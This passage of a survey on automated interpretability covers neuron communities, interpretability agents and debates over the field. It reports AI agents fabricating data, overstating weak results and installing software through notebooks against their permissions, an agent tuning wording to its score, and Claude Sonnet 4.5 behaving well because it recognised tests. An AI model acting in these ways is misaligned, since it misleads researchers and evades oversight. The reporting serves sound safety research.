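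An attribution graph describes one prompt, and a circuit from ACDC describes one task that a person chose. Neither shows whether the same group of units does the same job across ordinary text. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Goodfire, looked for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without specifying a task. They used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million aimed at particular behaviours.

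The first step finds the neurons that matter for each prompt. If h is a neuron's activation at the prompt's last token and ŷ is the token that the model considers most likely to come next, the neuron's attribution is

a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

This estimates how much log p(ŷ) would change if the activation were zero. The software keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. The researchers checked this method on prompts about addition, hours, months and weekdays, for which earlier work had identified the important neurons in layer 18. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 61% to 93% of those identified earlier, depending on the kind of prompt.

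The second step builds a graph that connects neurons that often appear together in these lists. A simple count would mostly connect neurons that appear often, so the software calculates a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce. Suppose two neurons each appear on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together about 10 times, with a standard deviation of about 3. If they appear together 50 times, the z-score is about 13. Two unrelated neurons that each appear on a million prompts would appear together about 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 300, so a count of 100,500 gives a z-score below 2. The software keeps pairs with a count of at least 5 and a z-score of at least 8.

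The third step divides the graph into communities, groups of neurons with strong connections to one another. It uses the Leiden algorithm, which searches for the division with the highest total score. A community's score is the sum of the z-scores between its members, minus a fixed penalty γ for each pair of members. For example, three neurons might have pairwise z-scores of 300, 300 and 40. With γ = 64, the three together score 640 − 192 = 448, more than any pair. With γ = 256, the three together score −128, while a pair with a z-score of 300 scores 44, so the community shrinks to two neurons.

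No single penalty suits every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues used six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

### Testing the communities

Neurons that often matter at the same time do not necessarily work together. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the communities on ten million new prompts, setting activations at the last token to zero. A community must pass all three tests in the same set of layers, which can be some or all of the layers that contain its members. The last column of the table gives the median results for one community on 8,000 prompts that end in the word "an".

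| Test | Neurons ablated in the chosen layers | KL divergence required | Result for "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

In the earlier example with "is" and "are", making the two equally likely gave a divergence of 0.19, which would narrowly pass the sufficiency test. Swapping their probabilities gave 0.83, enough to pass a necessity test. The layer test is needed because any group of neurons would look sufficient in a layer that the prediction doesn't depend on.

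The community for "an" has six neurons in these tests, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. They make the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally gives "essential" a probability of 75%. Ablating the six neurons changes its top prediction to "crucial", while ablating six randomly chosen neurons changes almost nothing. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, but the model makes nearly the same predictions with only these six and four always-on neurons. Ablating the community has little effect on some prompts, such as "to give you an", where the familiar phrase already makes "example" likely.

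The six neurons produce "essential" together with all the attention heads and the neurons in the other 26 layers, which still work normally. Those other parts presumably supply the meaning of the sentence, while the six neurons make the next word fit "an".

Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with all other neurons in these layers ablated except the always-on ones. The divergence was 0.06 with all six and 4.56 with none. It was 0.68 with only the neuron in layer 14, and 0.07 with that neuron and the one in layer 5. Yet removing any single neuron from the six, including the one in layer 14, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Someone who ablated these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the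 divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Most communities do simple things. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, sorted 5,281 of them into types. About 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and about 20% suppressed a particular word, such as "fraction". Only 3% dealt with grammar, but these applied to 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. Fewer than 4% involved retrieval or computation. When the researchers ablated one of these, a community of 42 neurons that supports multiplication, the model under study completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. The labels are less certain than the ablation results, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

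### What it means to explain a tenth of the prompts

A prompt counts as explained if at least one community passes all three tests on it. The share of new prompts depends on how many layers the same community has to account for:

| Requirement | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, with no more than 16 neurons in the community | about 6.7% |

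"Explained" here means only that, in a layer where a community passes the tests, the other neurons are nearly irrelevant to the prediction of one token. A community that passes in one layer leaves the model's other 31 layers, its attention heads and everything it computed at earlier tokens unexplained. Even a community that passes in twelve layers accounts for the MLPs in little more than a third of the model. The tests also don't show how the neurons produce their effect or what they respond to.

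Some of the coverage would arise even if the neurons were grouped badly. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities but kept each community's size and layers. The shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. A prompt needs only one success among thousands of communities and many sets of layers, so some are likely to pass by chance. A shuffled group may also contain one neuron strong enough to pass on its own. The real communities still explained more than three times as many prompts, which is good evidence that the grouping matters.

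The same experiment compared ways of choosing the important neurons. Choosing them by the size of their activations alone produced communities that explained only 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did. So a strongly active neuron may not matter much for the next token, which makes lists of strong activations a poor starting point for finding circuits.

About 90% of prompts remain unexplained, for several possible reasons. The model may spread many computations over too many neurons for a small community to capture. Other computations may be too rare for their neurons to appear together often enough, or the attributions may miss some of the neurons. At each value of γ, the algorithm also puts every neuron in only one community, although a neuron may take part in several computations. Because the method analyzes only the last token, it misses any group in which some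 neurons process the numbers in "2+5=" as they appear and others add them at the end. Some predictions may also stay the same whichever of the tested sets of layers is removed, in which case no community can pass the tests.

Trying more penalties would not help much, since 14 values of γ explained 10.4% of prompts and the chosen six explained 10.3%. The other limits are harder to separate, so 10.3% is not an upper bound on what small groups of neurons could explain. The result is also consistent with Tigges and colleagues' finding that a small fraction of neuron activations has most of the effect on any one input. A model could use few neurons on each prompt but combine them differently almost every time, so a search for recurring groups would find little.

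## Agents that design their own experiments

A model that describes a unit in one pass reads a fixed set of examples, and usually several descriptions fit them equally well. People who studied neurons by hand distinguished between such descriptions by testing new inputs, such as the drawings of corners for the curve detectors. A research agent tries to do this itself by proposing an explanation, designing and running an experiment that could disprove it, and revising the explanation based on the result. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls this field a "dream problem" for research agents, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and ablation can test many of the claims.

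### MAIA, an agent for vision models

Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, which runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. A user asks a question such as what a certain neuron responds to, and MAIA writes short Python programs to answer it. The programs can call these tools:

- **Top examples:** This tool finds the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activate the neuron. MAIA often starts here.
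- **New images:** An image generator draws whatever MAIA describes, and an editor changes an existing image, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse.
- **A second opinion:** A fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the earlier experiments, describes the active regions. This is meant to limit confirmation bias.
- **A log:** MAIA records results that it wants to use later.

If the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron contain bowties, MAIA can generate one image of a pet wearing a bowtie and another of a child wearing one, then check whether the neuron is active on both.

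Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN, the earlier one-pass method, on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. Human experts described a quarter of these neurons, using the same tools as MAIA. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that should not affect it. Another copy of GPT-4 took all 42 prompts for a neuron and picked the seven that best matched each description and the seven that matched it least. If a description is good, the best-matching images should activate the neuron strongly and the worst-matching ones should hardly activate it. MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three models and often did as well as the experts'. But like other tests that generate inputs from a description, this one barely penalises a description that is too narrow.

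The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the correct description and chose which of two candidates was closer to it. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. The experts had described only about 21 of these neurons, so 53% is best read as a tie.

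Another experiment tested whether MAIA's conclusions were useful. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against its own kind of background. On test pictures with different backgrounds, its accuracy was 73.1%. MAIA investigated 50 neurons in the last layer and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A new classifier that used only these 22 neurons reached 83.7%, compared with 75.7% when a standard statistical method used the same data to choose 22 neurons. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it had pictures without the misleading backgrounds, but MAIA was not given any such pictures.

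MAIA did worse when it could use only photographs or only generated images, and better with a stronger image generator, so its tools partly limited its performance. It also drew conclusions from small samples and sometimes favoured evidence for its first idea, and Shaham and colleagues say that people still need to supervise it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a later run with GPT-4o in which the first attempt left about 30 neurons without a description. Three open models could not replace GPT-4o because they failed to write working code or lost track of the images. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), MAIA is affordable for a handful of concepts but too expensive to be practical for a dictionary of thousands of learned features.

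### Agents for language-model features

A person has to tell MAIA which neuron to study. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system of two agents, one of which looks for features worth explaining. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, this agent collects prompts in Spanish and in other languages and records every feature's activations. A statistical test then picks out features that are reliably more active on the Spanish prompts, correcting for the thousands of features tested. A judge model keeps 0.2% to 4% of these features.

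The second agent explains a chosen feature. For each candidate description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then scores the description on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. It revises the description based on its weakest scores and repeats the process. The agent found that one feature in Gemma 2 responds to informal French, whereas the one-pass description was about knowledge and understanding of technology. For another feature, descriptions about computer code and about medical research did equally well after several rounds, so the agent reported the feature as polysemantic.

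In the main experiment, a one-pass description competed with up to four revisions by the same model. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates alone don't show that revising helps. With four revisions, a random ranking of five equally good descriptions would put a revision first 80% of the time. The chance rate is probably somewhat lower, because revisions of the same description tend to resemble each other. The agent also guided its revisions with the same seven measures that decided the winner.

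In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested an agent that works towards a score. They first checked 50 descriptions from EleutherAI's one-pass software by hand and found that 19 were too broad or narrow, wrong, unreadable, or about the input when the feature was about the output. They then built the agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and gave it tools designed to prevent these errors. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% across three automatic scores, compared with 83.8% for the one-pass software. Human experts, who could test their own prompts and steer the model, averaged 67.6%.

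The experts probably scored badly because of how the test works. One of them wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This description scored 59% on detection, while the one-pass description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The experts had also looked at weaker activations, and the judge model had trouble applying their more careful wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that many of the features have no clean short description, which would limit how well any method can score. They call the evidence for this weak, and such a limit is hard to distinguish from a flaw in the scoring.

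The agent adapted to its detection and fuzzing scores. It seldom used steering, which would have revealed features that are about the output, because steering didn't raise those scores. On one feature it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then rephrased its answer 45 times seeking a 2% improvement. Both the agent and the one-pass software did worse than a simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one.

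Describing each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70. At those prices, describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B once would cost about $180,000 to $780,000. Choi and colleagues' one-pass system produced two descriptions of every neuron for $21,000.

Stronger models have since done better. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it does to the output, and how the two are connected. Their agent can put every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and see which ones activate the feature, instead of searching a large text collection. Its tests of a description include near misses, which are texts that are close to the description but should not activate the feature.

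On 100 features, the new agent scored 91.4% on the input test, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent called SAGE. On the output test it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. TokenChange makes one attempt with no feedback, while the new agent could revise up to ten times using the scores themselves and used about 157 times as many tokens. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, is a fairer comparison because it received the same basic instructions. With no limit on its budget, it scored 94.0% on inputs and 54.8% on outputs for 25 features, so a capable general agent can do much of this work without a special design, but it used about 18 times as many tokens as the new agent.

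Liu and colleagues also had their agent save notes on successful revisions. With these notes, the share of new features whose three descriptions all passed rose from 58% to 92%. Two researchers rated the explained connections for 40 features without seeing the automatic scores, and their ratings mostly agreed with those scores (correlations of 0.81 and 0.78). For 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions had different meanings, so a single label would have left something out.

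### Re-analysing six published circuits

Circuits are harder for an agent to explain, because it has to work out what each component contributes to a task. Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could reproduce explanations that researchers had already published. They chose six circuits, including the one for the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small and another for the same task in Pythia-160M. The largest circuit, which LLaMA-7B uses to keep track of which object is in which box, had 64 attention heads. The agent received the list of components and 20 example prompts, so it did not have to find the circuits itself.

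The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time with three main tools. The logit lens converts a component's output into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, much as VocabProj does with a neuron's output vector. Activation patching swaps in the component's output from a different prompt. The third tool shows which tokens an attention head attends to. In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, often writing its own prompts for them. After explaining every component, Claude grouped them by function.

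Over three runs of the six tasks, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. GPT-5, acting as judge, then matched each explanation to the closest published one. The agent did fairly well, though it usually fell short of a perfect match. However, the freedom to design experiments brought no consistent improvement over a one-pass baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its explanations immediately.

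This test may be too coarse to show one. The judge only had to choose among the published groups, and each circuit had between two and seven. In the circuit for comparing years, one group contains all four MLPs and the other all eight attention heads, so anyone could sort the components correctly without an experiment. The test also gives no credit for a better investigation. When studying one of the heads that copy "Mary", the agent replaced giving with talking and listening, added a third person, and swapped people for companies. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and doesn't work for companies. The published account says the head copies whatever name it attends to. The two accounts predict different behaviour on new sentences, but a judge that looks for the nearest match could treat them as the same.

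### Why agreement with published papers proves little

The published explanations may themselves be wrong. In one of these six circuits, the agent lost marks for failing to confirm the doubtful "previous-token head" label. In the circuit for objects in boxes, researchers had described 40 heads as fetching the right object. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples and found that several did not fit this description. Some attended mostly to other tokens, some promoted the wrong object, and patching some of them made the right answer more likely.

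Claude may also have memorised the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for Mary and John without providing experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and correctly described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. A reader could not have detected any such recall from the agent's work, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes.

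A model can guess a paper's findings without remembering the paper. Claude said that it did not recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, yet it proposed an algorithm similar to the published one. There are few sensible ways to do a simple task, and the prompts reveal what the task is.

To find out how much the agent relied on its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results of each experiment with a shuffled version:

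(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the results are genuine, and at α = 1 they are noise. On the Mary and John task, the explanations hardly changed until α exceeded 0.7, then became much worse, so Claude was not simply reciting the paper. At lower values of α, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, but the pattern may also have remained detectable despite the noise. Suppose a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.8, and shuffling moves this weight to a random token. At α = 0.6, "Mary" keeps about 0.32 and the random token gets 0.48. But the random token changes from prompt to prompt, while the correct name gets about 0.32 every time, so someone comparing ten prompts could still see the pattern.

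### Swapping heads that are said to do the same job

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends, called KQ, and another that determines what it copies from there, called OV. The researchers swapped each set separately and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The distance between two heads is

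distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence.

They then used the silhouette score, a standard measure, to check whether the heads in each group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75, and swapping the distances would give −0.75. The table gives the average scores for five of the circuits and omits the sixth because the method covers only attention heads.

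| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

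Both automatic methods beat random grouping on every task, but neither consistently beat the other. Results varied a lot between runs, and researchers could use the score to pick the best run without an answer key. On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to match the published ones more closely.

Even the published groups have low scores, and on the colour task their score is close to zero. Either those groups are poor or the test misses similarities that matter. Two heads in different layers could do the same job on differently encoded information, and swapping their weights would then cause damage. Two heads with little effect on the output would look interchangeable whatever they do. The test also scores only the grouping, so a wrong description doesn't lower the score of a correct group. It doesn't solve the problem of memory either, since a model that remembers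 the published groups will score as well as those groups do. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### Circuits with a known program

Another way to avoid the problem is to use circuits that no paper has explained. For *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One of them reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Its MLP detects each "x", and an attention head then averages the results. The programs show the correct role of each of the 163 components in the collection. Khan and colleagues left out two circuits for the Mary and John task because agents might remember it.

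The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code to test it by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. At the end, it assigns each component one of five role tags, describes the component's role in words, and works out what the whole circuit does. Two judge models scored each written answer, and the lower score counted. The table shows the results as percentages, and its last column is how often the agent's code ran without an error.

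| Model | Correct tag | Quality of component descriptions | Correct task | Correct task without the hypothesis tests | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 60 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 65 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 69 | 80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 62 |

The tags are the easiest part, since an agent that always chose the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a better guide to what the agents understood, and they were often only partly correct. In a sample that Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the three strongest models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unexamined.

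Testing hypotheses raised the share of correctly identified tasks by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, and 3 or less for the other two. This is clearer evidence that experiments help than Haklay and colleagues found, although much of the agents' success came from the first hypothesis. Agents may be able to infer a lot about the task from the input-output examples alone. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure, it identified the task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the model and worked out the task from the examples. Its descriptions of individual components were worse than HyVE's.

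Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a natural circuit, ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini, which had been best at identifying the tasks in the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong, mainly because it assumed that components whose outputs resembled the answer caused it. Ablating several of these components makes no difference. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results show that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

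### Agents in everyday research

Research often lacks the well-defined questions that benchmarks give an agent. *You and Your Research Agent*, by Bissell, Byun and Balsam at Goodfire, describes several months of work with an agent called Scribe. In one trial, they gave Scribe the DNA model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. It found one that is active on genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already published this feature, so the result is stronger evidence that an agent can carry out such a search than that it can discover something new.

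The most useful change was to let Scribe work in a notebook, where it could load a large model once and then run short pieces of code. With ordinary scripts, a trivial mistake meant starting again. Notebooks also keep the code and results together for whoever checks them. However, they created a security problem, because some agents that were not allowed to install software noticed that they could do it through the notebook.

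A programmer's agent can run tests to check whether its code works, but no comparable test exists for whether a research finding is true. Goodfire found that its agents were too optimistic. When a bug prevented them from getting real data, they sometimes made up data and plotted the trend they expected. They described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", and accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from an obvious error. A second agent that criticises the first can catch some of these problems, and in one case GPT-5 spotted a mistake in Claude Sonnet 4's code. But people still had to check the results, which became the main limit on how many experiments were worth running.

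Critics also make mistakes. Tan and colleagues' MechEvalAgent checks whether automated interpretability research followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether the findings extend to new cases. According to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, MechEvalAgent's failures include reports of ablation studies that the code contradicts. Tan argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating the evaluators.

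Newer systems check their own conclusions as part of the process. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people set the research goal and four agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 do the research. One agent proposes hypotheses using a database of 13,000 studies, one runs the experiments, one checks whether the conclusions hold with other methods, data or models, and one decides what to revise. GPT-5.4 provides a separate review. In a test on 16 published papers, human experts and a judge model rated the system's reproductions more reliable than Claude Code's.

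Mechanist also studied how models handle other people's beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. A model should say "Los Angeles" if asked what James believes and "New Jersey" if asked where the final is. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, removing one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about fact stayed at 71%. Removing three other heads reduced accuracy on questions about fact from 78% to 21% and raised it on questions about belief to 100%.

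This is good evidence that the two kinds of question depend on different heads, and the agents could not have copied the finding from a well-known paper. The researchers call these "belief heads", but that name may be too strong, because the results would look much the same if the first head copied the place named in the prompt and the other three recalled the stored fact. Testing a prompt that mentions Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help to separate the two explanations.

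## Arguments for and against automating the search

Agents can run many more experiments than people could design by hand, but people still have to check the results. Researchers disagree about whether automating this work is the best way to make AI models safer. Some hope that a machine-made account of every unit would reveal dangerous behaviour before it does harm. Others doubt that people could learn what they need from such an account, or expect simpler methods to help sooner. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to explain whole models, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

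### Looking at every unit

One original aim of this research was to find problems that nobody knew to look for. As testingthewaters recalls, Elhage and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that developers and users were still discovering new capabilities, some of them harmful, in models that were years old. The researchers hoped that reverse engineering might reveal such problems earlier.

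People who study neurons by hand choose ones that look interesting or matter for a familiar task, so they may miss a dangerous neuron that does neither. Suppose 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons handled some rare and harmful instruction. Someone who studied 1,000 neurons chosen at random would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. Hand study is also slow, but missing rare neurons is the more serious problem, and studying a small sample more carefully doesn't fix it. Choi and colleagues' software described every neuron in the model.

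Even a search that describes every neuron tests only some of the possible inputs. Choi and colleagues looked for activating passages in a million conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. If a trigger phrase occurs once in 100 billion tokens, a web sample of that size has only about a 10% chance of containing it. If the phrase is missing, the description of a neuron that responds to it will cover only the neuron's other uses.

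Agents that write their own inputs can do somewhat better. Liu and colleagues' agent can try every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 tests for Llama 3. Trying every pair of tokens would take about 16 billion tests, and most phrases are longer than two tokens. Another option is to read the weights. A neuron that promotes the names of poisons would stand out in VocabProj's list even if no available text activated it, but this works only for neurons that affect the output that directly. Automation makes it practical to examine every neuron, but it can still miss a rare trigger.

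### Cheaper labour and repeated checks

Automation also becomes more attractive as AI models improve. OpenAI was counting on this in 2023, and Cammarata now recommends testing explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". Describing all 6.7 million neurons in the largest Llama 3 model would cost about $310,000 at Choi and colleagues' price of 4.6 cents per neuron, or between $2.6 million and $11.4 million with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent. The real costs would be higher because a larger subject model is more expensive to run, but a company that trains such models could probably afford them.

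The explainer might not have to be as capable as the model it explains. In November 2026, tsogt argued in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret larger ones because of the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If so, developers could use an older, better understood model to examine a new one.

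The evidence that shared representations help one model explain another is mixed. OpenAI's explanation scores fell as the subject models got larger, although the explainer stayed the same. Shared representations would also help least with concepts that only the stronger model has learned, which is where people most need help. A weaker model might recognise "Texas" in a stronger one but be unable to describe a concept it has not learned itself.

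Another advantage is that other researchers can repeat an automated study, whereas nobody can exactly repeat the long sessions in which Cammarata sorted image patches by eye. Software can describe the same units again with different texts or a different explainer, which is how van der Ben and colleagues discovered that individual fuzzing scores were unreliable. A team that scored descriptions by hand might never have noticed this. But repetition exposes only errors that change between runs, and a judge model that accepts vague descriptions will probably accept them every time.

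### Whether short explanations exist

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for more interpretability research. He expected it to help with more than safety, for example in biology, where models can predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns that people don't understand. A month later, Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that the explanations researchers are looking for may not exist.

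Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a kilobyte could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

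The same reasoning applies to a full set of automatic descriptions. Twenty words for each of the roughly 917,000 neuron poles in Llama-3.1-8B would come to about 18 million words, or about 110 megabytes. The model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, nearly 150 times as much. If the descriptions captured everything, someone could in principle rebuild the model from them. That is hard to believe, so the descriptions must leave out a great deal.

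Hendrycks and Hiscott think that what a short description leaves out is likely to be the important part. Such a description keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions. But much of a model's complexity is there to handle unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the cases in which a system does something dangerous. Huang and colleagues found such omissions even in OpenAI's best descriptions.

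One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to replace the model. Someone who wants to know why a model wrote "essential" after "an" can learn something from the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found, without an account of everything else the model can do. Automation also weakens the argument about memory, because a person can search 18 million words of explanation without reading them all or keeping them in mind. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, the parts at least have short descriptions. The point about exceptions still stands, because a search can't find exceptions that nobody wrote down.

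Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They cite neuron 221 in BERT, the partial results on Chinchilla, DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer. In 2020, researchers found that replacing layers of the network with random values barely changed some of these maps. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", which is too strong. By the time they wrote, researchers had rebuilt the curve circuit by hand, and Marks and colleagues had used a circuit to repair a biased classifier. But both involved small models, and neither made a deployed system safer.

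Hendrycks and Hiscott propose working from the top down instead, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems rather than air molecules. Researchers using representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that single components reveal little. But redundancy could also explain why behavior changes so little, as it does for the six neurons for "an".

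### Whether labels add up to understanding

Accurate labels for every neuron would not explain how the model works, because its behaviour depends on how the neurons interact. The number of interactions grows much faster than the number of neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 46 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and examining them all at one cent per pair would cost $460 million. Many computations also involve more than two neurons.

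Some units may make sense only as part of a computation. For instance, a neuron could count how many times the model has repeated some step. No property of the text would match its activations, so an explainer that reads passages would probably label it uninterpretable. In other cases there may be no unit to label. A chess program that compares thousands of continuations may choose a move because it did best overall, without any single part of the program representing the reason. Similarly, a model could mislead people without having a neuron for deception, and a search of its labels would miss the problem.

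Researchers who favour automation can reply that labels are only the first step. Software can also group neurons and test the groups by ablation, as Shilov and colleagues did, and an agent can use the labels to choose which neurons to test first. An incomplete index of labels is still useful, as long as nobody treats a search that finds nothing as proof that a model is safe.

An explainer may also be mistaken or untrustworthy, so people need evidence about a model that doesn't depend only on the explainer's word.

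### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

The objection that has most changed large teams' work is that simpler methods may improve safety sooner. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse engineer neural networks completely. The team would instead work directly on problems that developers need to solve before AI becomes much more powerful, using whatever methods worked.

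Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore compared the model's activations on two prompts, one designed to seem like a test and one designed not to. The difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector that roughly represents "this is a test". When the team subtracted this vector from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

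The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5's internals, but could still repair a test that had stopped working. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts. However, the 8% may not be the true rate, because changing a model's activations can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is showing that an intervention has removed the model's awareness of being tested rather than changing its behaviour in some other way.

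They give several reasons for the change. Models now show behaviour worth studying directly, including signs of scheming and of noticing tests, which older models did not. Progress towards complete explanations had disappointed them, both in their own work and in others'. Most existing techniques also work poorly on the behaviour that matters most, when a large model reasons at length and uses tools over many steps. Each step depends on randomly chosen tokens and on results from outside the model, so even a perfect account of how it chooses one token would leave much to explain. Backup components also make ablation less informative.

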